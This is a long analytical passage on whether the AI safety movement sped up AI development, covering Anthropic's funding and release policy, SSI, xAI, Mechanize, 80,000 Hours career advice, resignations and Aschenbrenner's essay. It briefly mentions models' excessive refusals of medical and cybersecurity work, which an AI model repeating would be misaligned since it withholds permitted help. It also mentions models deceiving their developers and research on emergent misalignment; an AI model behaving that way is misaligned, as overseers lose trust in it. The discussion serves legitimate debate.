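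Anthropic also began to replace the human judges with a model that judges answers according to written principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. This costs far less than hiring labellers. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that it took the company further from the RLHF inventors' goal of a principled way for people to check what an AI does. He thinks Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its own models are deceiving it. One reader objected that Anthropic has published methods for looking inside its models, including ways to find signals that become active when a model conceals something. Another replied that those methods detect deception only when the model is explicitly thinking about it.

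For mathematics and programming, developers can often use an automatic check as the reward instead of labellers' opinions. Teams that had worked on RLHF could still use their experience of running reinforcement learning on large language models. Human judgement remains valuable where no automatic check exists, for example on whether an explanation is clear, a refusal is reasonable or a joke is funny.

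## What did Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and other breakaway companies change?

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, seven months after it announced GPT-3. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 with him also left, including his sister Daniela, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown. In early 2021 they founded Anthropic as an "AI safety and research company". Critics of the safety movement treat Anthropic as their strongest example of the movement speeding up AI, because its stated purpose was safety, people who feared AI paid for its first two years, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead.

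### Why they left

Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that several of the group complained to members of OpenAI's board about Sam Altman. They thought he had settled the Microsoft deal and the commercial release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who objected believe they still had a say. Hao accepts that the disagreement over safety was real, but thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI was developed. Alexander says Amodei constantly insisted that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release.

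Kaplan's research on scaling laws implied that each new generation of models would cost far more to train than the last, so a new company had to start soon or it would never catch up. "We're on a clock," one of those who left told Hao. Amodei, who had said in 2017 that he hoped to get the growing number of AI organisations to cooperate, was now starting another.

### The first $704 million

Anthropic (2021) announced its first investment, of $124 million, in May of that year. Jaan Tallinn led the round, which included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2022 the company, which had around 40 employees, raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruist causes, led that round. He invested $500 million, about 71% of everything Anthropic had raised by then, in non-voting shares.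 FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers.

Tallinn doubts that his money made much difference. He said in 2025 that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that without investors worried about AI, Anthropic would have gone to venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks Anthropic's founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He conceded that being able to point to such investors may have helped with recruiting.

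He's probably right about the 2021 round. Investors were already funding language model companies before ChatGPT. Cohere, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021, and Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman started after leaving DeepMind, raised $225 million in 2022. But $580 million was far more than either raised, so Bankman-Fried's money probably let Anthropic train larger models in 2022 than it could have afforded with ordinary investors. That advantage lasted about a year, because after ChatGPT almost any well-known AI researcher could raise large sums.

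Tallinn's old aim of displacing investors who don't care about safety also fits Anthropic better than it fitted DeepMind, if venture capitalists really were waiting to invest. But displaced investors still have their money, and some would have put it into another AI company.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans. Tallinn said the same worry had made him hesitate, and that he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It still isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused to invest. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, which he thinks is worth most if AI advances very quickly. That is a reasonable hedge for a philanthropist, but it would justify investing in almost any successful AI company.

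### The case for a place at the frontier

The founders set out their reasoning in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). They expected AI to advance very fast whatever they did, and thought nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well. They gave four reasons for studying the problem on the largest models:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
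- Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, don't work on small models.
- Researchers need to see how a safety method changes as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

The history of RLHF supports the point about debate, since Paul Christiano had underestimated by a factor of about 100 how large a model such methods would need. But a company can have access to large models without owning the best one or selling it to the public, and a laboratory one generation behind could do most of the experiments. The argument for building and selling competitive models also depends on money. Large models cost so much to train that a company without rich patrons needs revenue, and customers mostly pay for models that are as good as a competitor's.

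Anthropic also argued that research alone wasn't enough, and that somebody had to build an organisation that could quickly put the latest safety methods into real products. Amodei later spoke of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would adopt safety practices and competitors would feel pressure to copy them. This could work only if other companies saw Anthropic as a competitor.

The founders saw the danger in this plan. They wrote that research motivated by safety must not bring dangerous systems into use sooner, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. They called this a balancing act but gave no rule for judging whether they had the balance right.

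### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's public statements don't contain a promise to stay behind its competitors, though critics often accuse it of breaking one. In the 2021 funding announcement, Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though he expected to focus on research at first.

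Critics most often quote Anthropic's statement in *Core views on AI safety* that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic gave this as its reason for generally not publishing its capabilities research. It didn't promise there to refrain from doing such research or from selling the results. The same paragraph comes close to describing a release policy. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and had begun deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

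Amodei seems to have gone further in private. Moskovitz came away believing there was a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, who discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, similarly understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but sell only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to release a better model before catching up. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive who invested in Anthropic in 2022, reportedly had the same impression.

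One employee who had looked into the strategy before joining recalled hearing something vaguer, that Anthropic would think carefully about the timing of releases and advance capabilities for the sake of safety research. Other employees told a critic that the company had held back for a while but had never committed to doing so.

In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a plan for investors that cast further doubt on the private assurances. In it, Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Investors were very unlikely to put up that much money for a model the company would not sell, although training one without selling it would have been compatible with what Gwern had heard.

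Anthropic seems to have had a real policy in 2022, which Amodei apparently described to at least two well-informed people in terms they took as firm. The company then seems to have dropped it without saying so. No known document binds Anthropic to anything, but the assurances mattered because they went to people who feared a race and were deciding whether to support the company. Recollections of private conversations can't establish whether Amodei misled them or changed his mind after ChatGPT.

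### From holding back to leading

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is the best evidence that its founders' fear of a race affected what they did. Amodei said in February 2026 that they had worried about setting off an arms race and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). By then he had an interest in telling the story that way, but the company had given a similar account in March 2023, when it had much less to gain from it.

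Anthropic's restraint caused little delay. If it had released Claude that summer, the chatbot boom might have begun a few months earlier, but OpenAI started it in November. Hao has reported that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, just by being a plausible competitor, Anthropic contributed to the race it was trying not to start. Holding Claude back had its most lasting effect on which company led, because it gave OpenAI the consumer market.

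For the next year Anthropic stayed roughly where Gwern expected. It released Claude in March 2023 and Claude 2 in July. Claude 2 could take in about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could, but it was clearly weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model.

Anthropic's investors were changing too. When it raised its third round of funding in May 2023, it gave a board seat to Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Amazon then invested $8 billion in two stages, more than ten times what Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds.

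In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks". Defenders pointed out that the largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 only narrowly on most tests and lost to a newer version of GPT-4 on some. That is a fair reply to the claim that Claude 3 was a large advance, but a company with a policy of selling second-best models wouldn't have advertised the best scores. In October 2024 Anthropic became the first large developer to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself, moving the cursor and typing, though it worked poorly at first.

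By November 2026 nothing remained of the old policy. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it had compared. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

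Anthropic has also begun to market its models like an ordinary software company. In September 2026 it told customers that new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60% less often. OpenAI, meanwhile, was warning that the safeguards on its new model might stop legitimate tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's announcement shows what it thought customers wanted to hear shortly before it sold shares to the public, but it doesn't prove that the company became less careful, because fewer interruptions may only mean fewer false alarms.

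### "Moderate accelerationists"

In September 2025, Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made the most detailed case against Anthropic's leaders. He argued that they had acted from the beginning as "moderate accelerationists", choosing actions that sped up AI and justifying them with poor arguments about safety. He acknowledged that he was presenting only one side.

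Ellen's two main charges are that Amodei's circle scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that it then founded a company that claimed to put safety first but competed on capabilities. He thinks each of these brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing the same people did later could make up for it.

He also described a pattern in which founders voice fears about AI, attracting worried engineers and investors. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant for computing power, its leaders stop listening to the people who joined for safety, and the disappointed ones back a new company. By his count this has happened three times, with DeepMind and Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic and Amazon. The pattern is real, and it should have made the investors of 2021 more suspicious. Ellen also pointed out that Anthropic's newer directors, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, had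 experience in growing companies and not in safety.

Ellen's charge about scaling is much stronger than his charge about Anthropic. He conceded that none of the Anthropic releases he listed, up to the end of 2024, went far beyond what competitors already had. If that's right, founding Anthropic can't have sped up AI development much in its first four years, and the damage he attributes to it would have to come from pressure on other companies or from what it has done since.

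Ellen's conclusion also depends on a belief that most of Anthropic's supporters reject. He thinks nobody will ever be able to keep fully autonomous AI under control, so he sees almost no value in safety research at the frontier. If he is right, no speedup is justified. Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable has to weigh the research against the speedup, and could accept every date and quotation in Ellen's essay and still approve of Anthropic.

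An employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong, but didn't go through them. Another reader offered a better defence, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on the leading models, people who worry less will do the work, and it will slow down only a little. The reader granted that Anthropic's leaders had sped up AI significantly, but said that one extra worried employee has a tiny effect on the pace and might have a larger one on how carefully the company behaves.

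The argument that somebody else would have done the work anyway is more convincing for an individual engineer than for Anthropic's founders. If an engineer turns down a job at Anthropic, somebody else will fill it. But the founders left OpenAI and created a company that otherwise wouldn't have existed.

Defenders also argue that a worried company at the front can help to slow everyone down. A leading laboratory gives something up by asking for a pause, unlike one that has fallen far behind, so governments have more reason to listen to it. Amodei now calls publicly for companies to coordinate on a slower pace, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But earlier that year Kaplan said, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. So Anthropic may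 slow down briefly by itself, but for longer only if others do too, and the value of its lead depends largely on whether it can bring that about.

### Did Anthropic add to the race or divide it?

At first, Anthropic mainly moved researchers from OpenAI to a new company. Its founders lost access to Microsoft's supercomputers and had to rent their own, which probably slowed their work for a year or so. Their departure doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI much, since it finished training GPT-4 without them in August 2022.

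Anthropic's early money was mostly new to AI. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried would more likely have given it away or invested it in something else than put it into another language model company. But $704 million is now a small sum in this industry, and it mattered mainly because it kept Anthropic near the front of the field until ordinary investors arrived.

The effect of the later money is harder to judge. Many of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, so most of its revenue doesn't represent extra demand for AI. Chips are scarce, so a chip Anthropic rents this year is usually one a competitor can't have. Over several years, supply can grow, because manufacturers and data centre builders expand when a buyer promises to pay. As a third large buyer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments, Anthropic therefore adds to total computing power, though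 its competitors would have placed some of those orders instead.

Competition also affects prices. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Cheaper models spread faster, and companies that can't rely on high prices have to keep releasing better models.

Anthropic clearly intensified the race and changed who leads it. Its effect on when powerful AI arrives was probably small until 2024 and has grown since. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had one fewer strong rival in programming, where Claude did best, and less reason to hurry. A total speedup of several months by late 2026 seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

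### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever tried to avoid the commercial pressures that had changed OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2024, seven months after he helped remove Altman and then changed his mind, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They said the company would build safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it had done so.

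This didn't deter investors. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others invested $1 billion in September 2024, when SSI was three months old, at a valuation of $5 billion. By the summer of 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion and had no revenue. Only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, so it had raised more than $200 million for each of them. Gross had left in June 2025, and Sutskever had taken over as chief executive.

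In July 2026 Nvidia bought a substantial stake in SSI, reportedly for $5 billion. SSI said the deal would increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Until then SSI had mostly used Google's chips. The Chinese journalist 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, puts SSI's value at about $32 billion and says Sutskever thinks current language models bring diminishing returns because they generalise poorly. He is looking for a way of learning that is closer to how the brain works.

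So far Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has added little to the AI race. It isn't competing for customers, it publishes almost nothing that a competitor could copy, and it employs very few researchers. Most of its investors are in the business of funding AI companies and would probably have put the money into others. Nvidia, one of the investors, will probably get part of its money back as payment for chips.

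If Sutskever is right, a new method of learning that works much better than today's could speed up AI more than rival chatbots do. SSI might keep the method secret, but it let Nvidia, which sells chips to all of SSI's competitors, see its confidential research before investing. SSI may also abandon its plan to sell nothing. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that the company might be about to show its first product. SSI has said very little about how it will make a superintelligence safe, so outsiders have only the founders' word that its research differs from capabilities research.

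### xAI

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He presented the company as a safer alternative to OpenAI and Google. He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe".

The argument that an AI would protect people because it found them interesting is weak. Scientists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. An AI that valued people only as a subject of study might do the same to us, or keep only a few people alive. xAI also didn't behave like an unusually careful company. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI released a new version within days.

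xAI probably added more to the race in its first two years than Anthropic did in its own. Musk hired researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which only moved them. But he raised about $12 billion in 2024, and his engineers built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. Other companies had been taking far longer over projects of that size, and the speed of the work put pressure on them to build faster. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, which gave it access to still more money.

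It is doubtful how much of this the AI safety movement caused. In 2015 Musk had little reason to start an AGI laboratory except fear and distrust of Google. By 2023 ChatGPT had shown that there was a huge market for AI, he had fallen out with OpenAI, and he owned a social network full of text to train on. He would very likely have started an AI company by then even if he had never worried about extinction.

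### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett founded Mechanize in April 2025 without claiming a safety motive. They had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize aims to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces and sells them to AI developers for reinforcement learning. In these workplaces, an AI model practises tasks such as programming, and automatic checks reward it for success.

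Many people in the movement felt betrayed. Open Philanthropy had paid for Epoch's research to help people prepare for advanced AI, and three of the researchers then used what they had learned to try to bring it about sooner. But Epoch had always employed people with different views of AI's dangers, and its data was public, so any company could have used it.

In an essay later in 2025, Mechanize's founders argued that full automation is coming whether or not any particular group takes part, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it. If it is coming regardless, their own company can't matter much. Mechanize is small, and larger firms such as Surge and Mercor also supply AI developers with training tasks and expert feedback. Still, a good training environment can improve the models of every developer that buys it, whereas a new laboratory's methods usually help only that laboratory.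 Mechanize moved three researchers from studying the pace of AI to increasing it. With so many other suppliers, the company has probably changed that pace by days or weeks at most.

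## Did career advice and training programmes staff the companies?

The AI safety movement gave the companies people as well as ideas and money. Its best-known careers service, 80,000 Hours, a charity with roots in effective altruism, has pointed readers towards jobs at AI companies for years. Other organisations in the movement train new safety researchers, some of whom join the same companies. Critics say this supplied talented, idealistic staff to businesses that were racing to build AGI.

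The 2017 interview in which Dario Amodei said he feared an arms race was an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, and it also covered how listeners could start careers in AI. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, and few other employers would pay anyone to work on the safety of advanced AI, so it was an obvious place for 80,000 Hours to send readers who were worried about AI.

### What 80,000 Hours told its readers

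80,000 Hours first published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in June 2023. The charity thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, though it wasn't sure how well any of them balanced safety against commercial success. It believed some readers could do the most good at one of these companies, even in a job outside safety. One reason was *career capital*, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that a person can use later.

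80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest in assessing Anthropic. It discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The charity also runs a job board, which drew more anger than the article did. Critics complained that readers could click from a listing straight to a company's application page without learning about the risks. One told the staff that some of the jobs looked like lobbying or general engineering. 80,000 Hours disagreed, and replied that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers. Other critics later wanted OpenAI removed from the job board. One doubted that any qualified person, in any job at OpenAI, would advance safety faster than capabilities.

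80,000 Hours did look for opposing views. It asked 22 people whether somebody worried about AI should take a job that makes AI more capable, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent thought a junior employee would probably learn enough to outweigh the harm. Another thought nobody had a plan for surviving AGI, so nobody should publish advances or show them off: "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." A third thought it depended more on the type of work, since making large models cheaper to train would bring AGI closer but most student projects would make no difference.

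Several respondents worried more about how a company would change its recruits than about what the recruits would contribute to it. One respondent could easily imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends there, and becoming convinced that the danger was overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that view. This respondent suggested that recruits keep friends who still worried about AI.

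The replies show that the charity knew how serious the objection was while it went on recommending some of these jobs. But there were only eleven, all from people the charity had picked, so they can't establish what most experts thought.

### What changed in 2024

In May 2024, 80,000 Hours decided to revise its advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* because the past year's events had made it more concerned (Koehler, 2024). OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Several senior members of the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, had then resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. OpenAI had also used money to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

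In the new version, published in August 2024, 80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It still favours jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy work. It thinks the vast majority of other jobs, from research on larger models to sales and fundraising, mainly speed up AI, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also advises anyone who joins to be financially and psychologically ready to quit, and lists government institutes, non-profits and universities as alternatives.

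80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at a leading company that their influence "may disappear soon" and urges them to use it. Its examples include Jade Leung, who left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

In its 2024 advice, 80,000 Hours told readers that fine-tuning and other work after pretraining was generally thought less likely than scaling to speed up progress towards powerful AI. Since early 2025, however, more of the gains have come from that work. A reader who chose fine-tuning as the more cautious option may have joined the part of the company that would soon contribute most to that progress.

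### How many people went?

There is no reliable figure for the share of AI company staff who came through the movement. The best-known training programme is MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The rise in applications shows that many more people want to do safety research, but not where they end up working.

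Other evidence shows that people go from the movement to the companies, but not how many. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* describes the work of Owain Evans, a MATS mentor who contributed to research that uncovered "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Many of the people who did this and related work later collaborated with AI companies or joined them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes moving from the movement's main funder to a job helping to design Claude's character. People also go the other way. According to Transformer, the founder of the testing organisation METR and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

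Surveys of former trainees provide limited evidence. People who have left the field are less likely to reply, and "works at Anthropic" could describe someone who tests models for deception or someone who makes them better at programming. Surveys also can't show whether a programme changed a person's career or accepted someone who would have joined a company anyway.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of people do capabilities work there because they think it's good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, and that they wouldn't do such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no data. A job listing on Simplify, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst*, puts Anthropic's staff at between 5,001 and 10,000, so 100 such people would be 1–2% of the total. If progress depended only on the number of staff, losing them would set the company back four to seven days a year. The delay could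 be several times longer if most of them are researchers, since researchers are only part of the staff, or it could be shorter, because computing power limits what any researcher can do.

The training programmes also came too late to have staffed the projects that critics complain about most. MATS began around the end of 2021. By then OpenAI had built GPT-3 and made RLHF work on language, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Career advice is older and could have mattered more, but Amodei, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and John Schulman were all skilled researchers who would have had little trouble joining OpenAI without it.

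### Would somebody else have taken the job?

For a single job, the defence that somebody else would have done the work depends on how good the next candidate is. Suppose a company's second choice would have done nine-tenths as much work as its first. By accepting, the first choice adds only a tenth of a researcher's work to the company's output. If the work does harm, the extra harm is small, and the experience might be worth it.

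80,000 Hours doesn't find this argument very strong. A job offer is some evidence that the company expects more from that person than from the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies can't find enough good people, in which case an extra recruit means more work gets done. The charity also argues on moral grounds that people who believe a job is harmful have good reason not to do it themselves, even if somebody else will.

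The replacement argument also leaves out what happens to the runner-up. An engineer who narrowly misses a job at Anthropic will probably get one at another AI company. A newcomer to the field can therefore add only a tenth of a researcher to their own employer but almost a whole researcher to the industry.

The argument is weakest for small teams and unusual skills. Anthropic had around 40 employees in 2022, so if ten of them joined only because they feared AI, those ten were a quarter of the company. According to *What just happened?*, Shane Legg's safety team and his AGI team at DeepMind both had trouble recruiting around 2018 because they took AGI seriously. The safety team mainly hired people without the usual background in machine learning, and the AGI team couldn't find enough research scientists. If a scientist had turned down a job on the AGI team, it might well have gone unfilled.

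It also works poorly for people who join because of a company's reputation for safety. If Samin is right about the dozens of people he describes, they wouldn't have done the same work at a rival. Anthropic could have filled their posts, but partly by hiring from OpenAI and Google, which would then have had fewer people. So a reputation for safety can bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities research.

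One contributor quoted by 80,000 Hours estimated the effect of a single person. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. The contributor thought this mattered much less than the good a safety-minded person could do with the skills they gained, but said this reasoning doesn't work for big funders or companies. It doesn't really work for a careers service either, because if a few hundred readers take the same advice, the service is responsible for their combined effect.

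Richard Ngo takes this further in *What just happened?*, arguing that even individuals should choose as if they were deciding for many people, because others may copy them and people who share their worries are likely to reason in the same way. He thinks anyone who followed this rule would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation in the hope of limiting the harm it does. Ngo admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

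### Are the programmes to blame for the companies?

In March 2026 an essay defending "capacity-building", which means recruiting and training people to work on AI risk, started an argument about its record. One critic wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from capacity-building, and that if the companies count, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. A defender answered that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement. The defender also doubted that people would have used the extra time well if AI had developed more slowly, since fewer of them would have been thinking about the danger. And with so much money now going into AI, training a few more people can hardly speed it up.

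The defender's last point is the strongest, though it is more about the future than about what has happened so far. The critic's charge is fair only if "capacity-building" includes conferences, books and web forums. Demis Hassabis did meet Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, but no fellowship or careers adviser founded DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015.

Oliver Habryka agreed that benefits must be counted as broadly as costs, but still found it plausible that the net effect was strongly negative. He thought some programmes were predictably very good and others very bad. His rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. A funder could apply this test to each programme without settling who was to blame for OpenAI. MATS would be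 a hard case, because it teaches safety research but some of its graduates go to the companies.

### Resigning, refusing and moving elsewhere

In August 2026 Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to advance frontier AI capabilities. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his stock options, which makes a financial motive unlikely.

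Coxon's departure can't have slowed Anthropic noticeably, but it prompted his former colleagues to speak. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Sam Marks, another researcher there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear is the replacement argument applied to a whole company instead of one employee.

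Some people in the movement thought Coxon had chosen the wrong method. They argued that worried employees should stay, refuse to do harmful work and make the company fire them. An employee who refused but kept the job, they said, would also stop the company from giving it to someone with fewer scruples. Others replied that a company would sideline such employees until it had a better excuse to dismiss them. They added that outsiders can easily check whether an employee has resigned, but can't check whether one who stays is refusing anything.

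Irving left company research more quietly, for the British government's institute, in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives two main reasons besides his unease about speeding up AI. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, so somebody had to help governments and companies coordinate. He also expected to achieve more at the institute than on a company's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one told him to go. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that those reasons still hold, though he was leaving the institute for family reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation he co-founded.

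The movement listens most to people like these, which may encourage others to join the companies. One reader of *What just happened?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became one of its best-known critics, owes much of his audience to having worked there, and that hardly anyone would have heard of him if he had been too cautious to join. In early 2023, the reader's own research group had ideas for making language models more capable, but chose not to publish or pursue them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

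## Did warnings about AI attract money and rivals?

The AI safety movement may also have influenced people who never joined it. A warning that AI could end the world implies that AI will be immensely powerful, and some listeners act only on the implication. An investor who believes AI will be that powerful will want to own a share of it, and a government will want to have it before its enemies do. Even people who take the danger seriously can respond this way. Demis Hassabis's warning about Mars, for example, gave Elon Musk a reason to get into AI.

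The effect of warnings is hard to separate from ordinary business. Since ChatGPT, people have had a simpler reason to invest in AI, because customers pay for it. Money that arrived before there was a product, as DeepMind's did, is therefore better evidence than money that arrived later. The evidence is also stronger if investors or officials name a warning as their reason. Even then, the warning made a difference only if they learned something from it that they wouldn't soon have learned from using a chatbot.

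### An essay about winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner came from inside the movement. He co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group, worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says the real reason was a memo criticising the company's security, which OpenAI denies. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that scaling would soon lead to AGI and then superintelligence. He started an investment fund of the same name at the same time, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

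Aschenbrenner argues that safety depends on the US staying ahead of China. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay, he argues that a country a year or more ahead on superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. He compares it to the Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. He thinks China could catch up by building power stations faster than the US and stealing American methods. If the two countries were only two months apart, neither would dare to slow down. With a two-year lead, the US could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty is "fanciful", because either side could gain a permanent advantage by secretly breaking it. He proposes that once the US is sure to win, it should offer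 China a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

This plan works only if the US builds up its lead without provoking China into a serious effort of its own. Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese companies were well behind in 2024, but he worried about what the Communist Party would do once it "wakes up to AGI". He expected this to happen anyway as AI began to earn large sums and automate programming, which is reasonable, but a famous American essay calling for a race, like his, could still have made it happen sooner.

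In a comment reprinted in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Gwern asked what the US would do if it got AGI a year before China. Gwern argued that China would see AGI was possible and start racing seriously, and the US would have to attack China's AI projects, buy China off, or watch it catch up. Aschenbrenner wants the US to offer China a deal. But he also expects each side to be tempted to strike first, and a country about to lose permanently may prefer striking to accepting a deal.

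### Who acted on it?

Some investors say the essay impressed them. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put his own money into the fund and now advises it, told Goldman that he found the essay "provocative". He was also struck that Aschenbrenner and his research director, the longtime AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, had inside knowledge of the field. The fund's first backers are weaker evidence of the essay's influence, because some already knew Aschenbrenner before he published it. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had reportedly met him in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman got to know him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts.

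Aschenbrenner's opinion also influenced an investment decision outside his own fund at least once. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, investors sold AI shares in a panic. A large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

Many safety researchers were angry. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that people who worry about extinction "basically think he sold out", because he had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. Others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad more people were hearing them. One governance expert said the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. If so, the essay mainly told outsiders what AI companies already believed, perhaps a year or two before they would have worked it out from the companies' spending.

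### What the fund's money did

The fund managed $1.5 billion in October 2025. It passed $20 billion less than two years after its launch (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn*) and had $45 billion by July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*).

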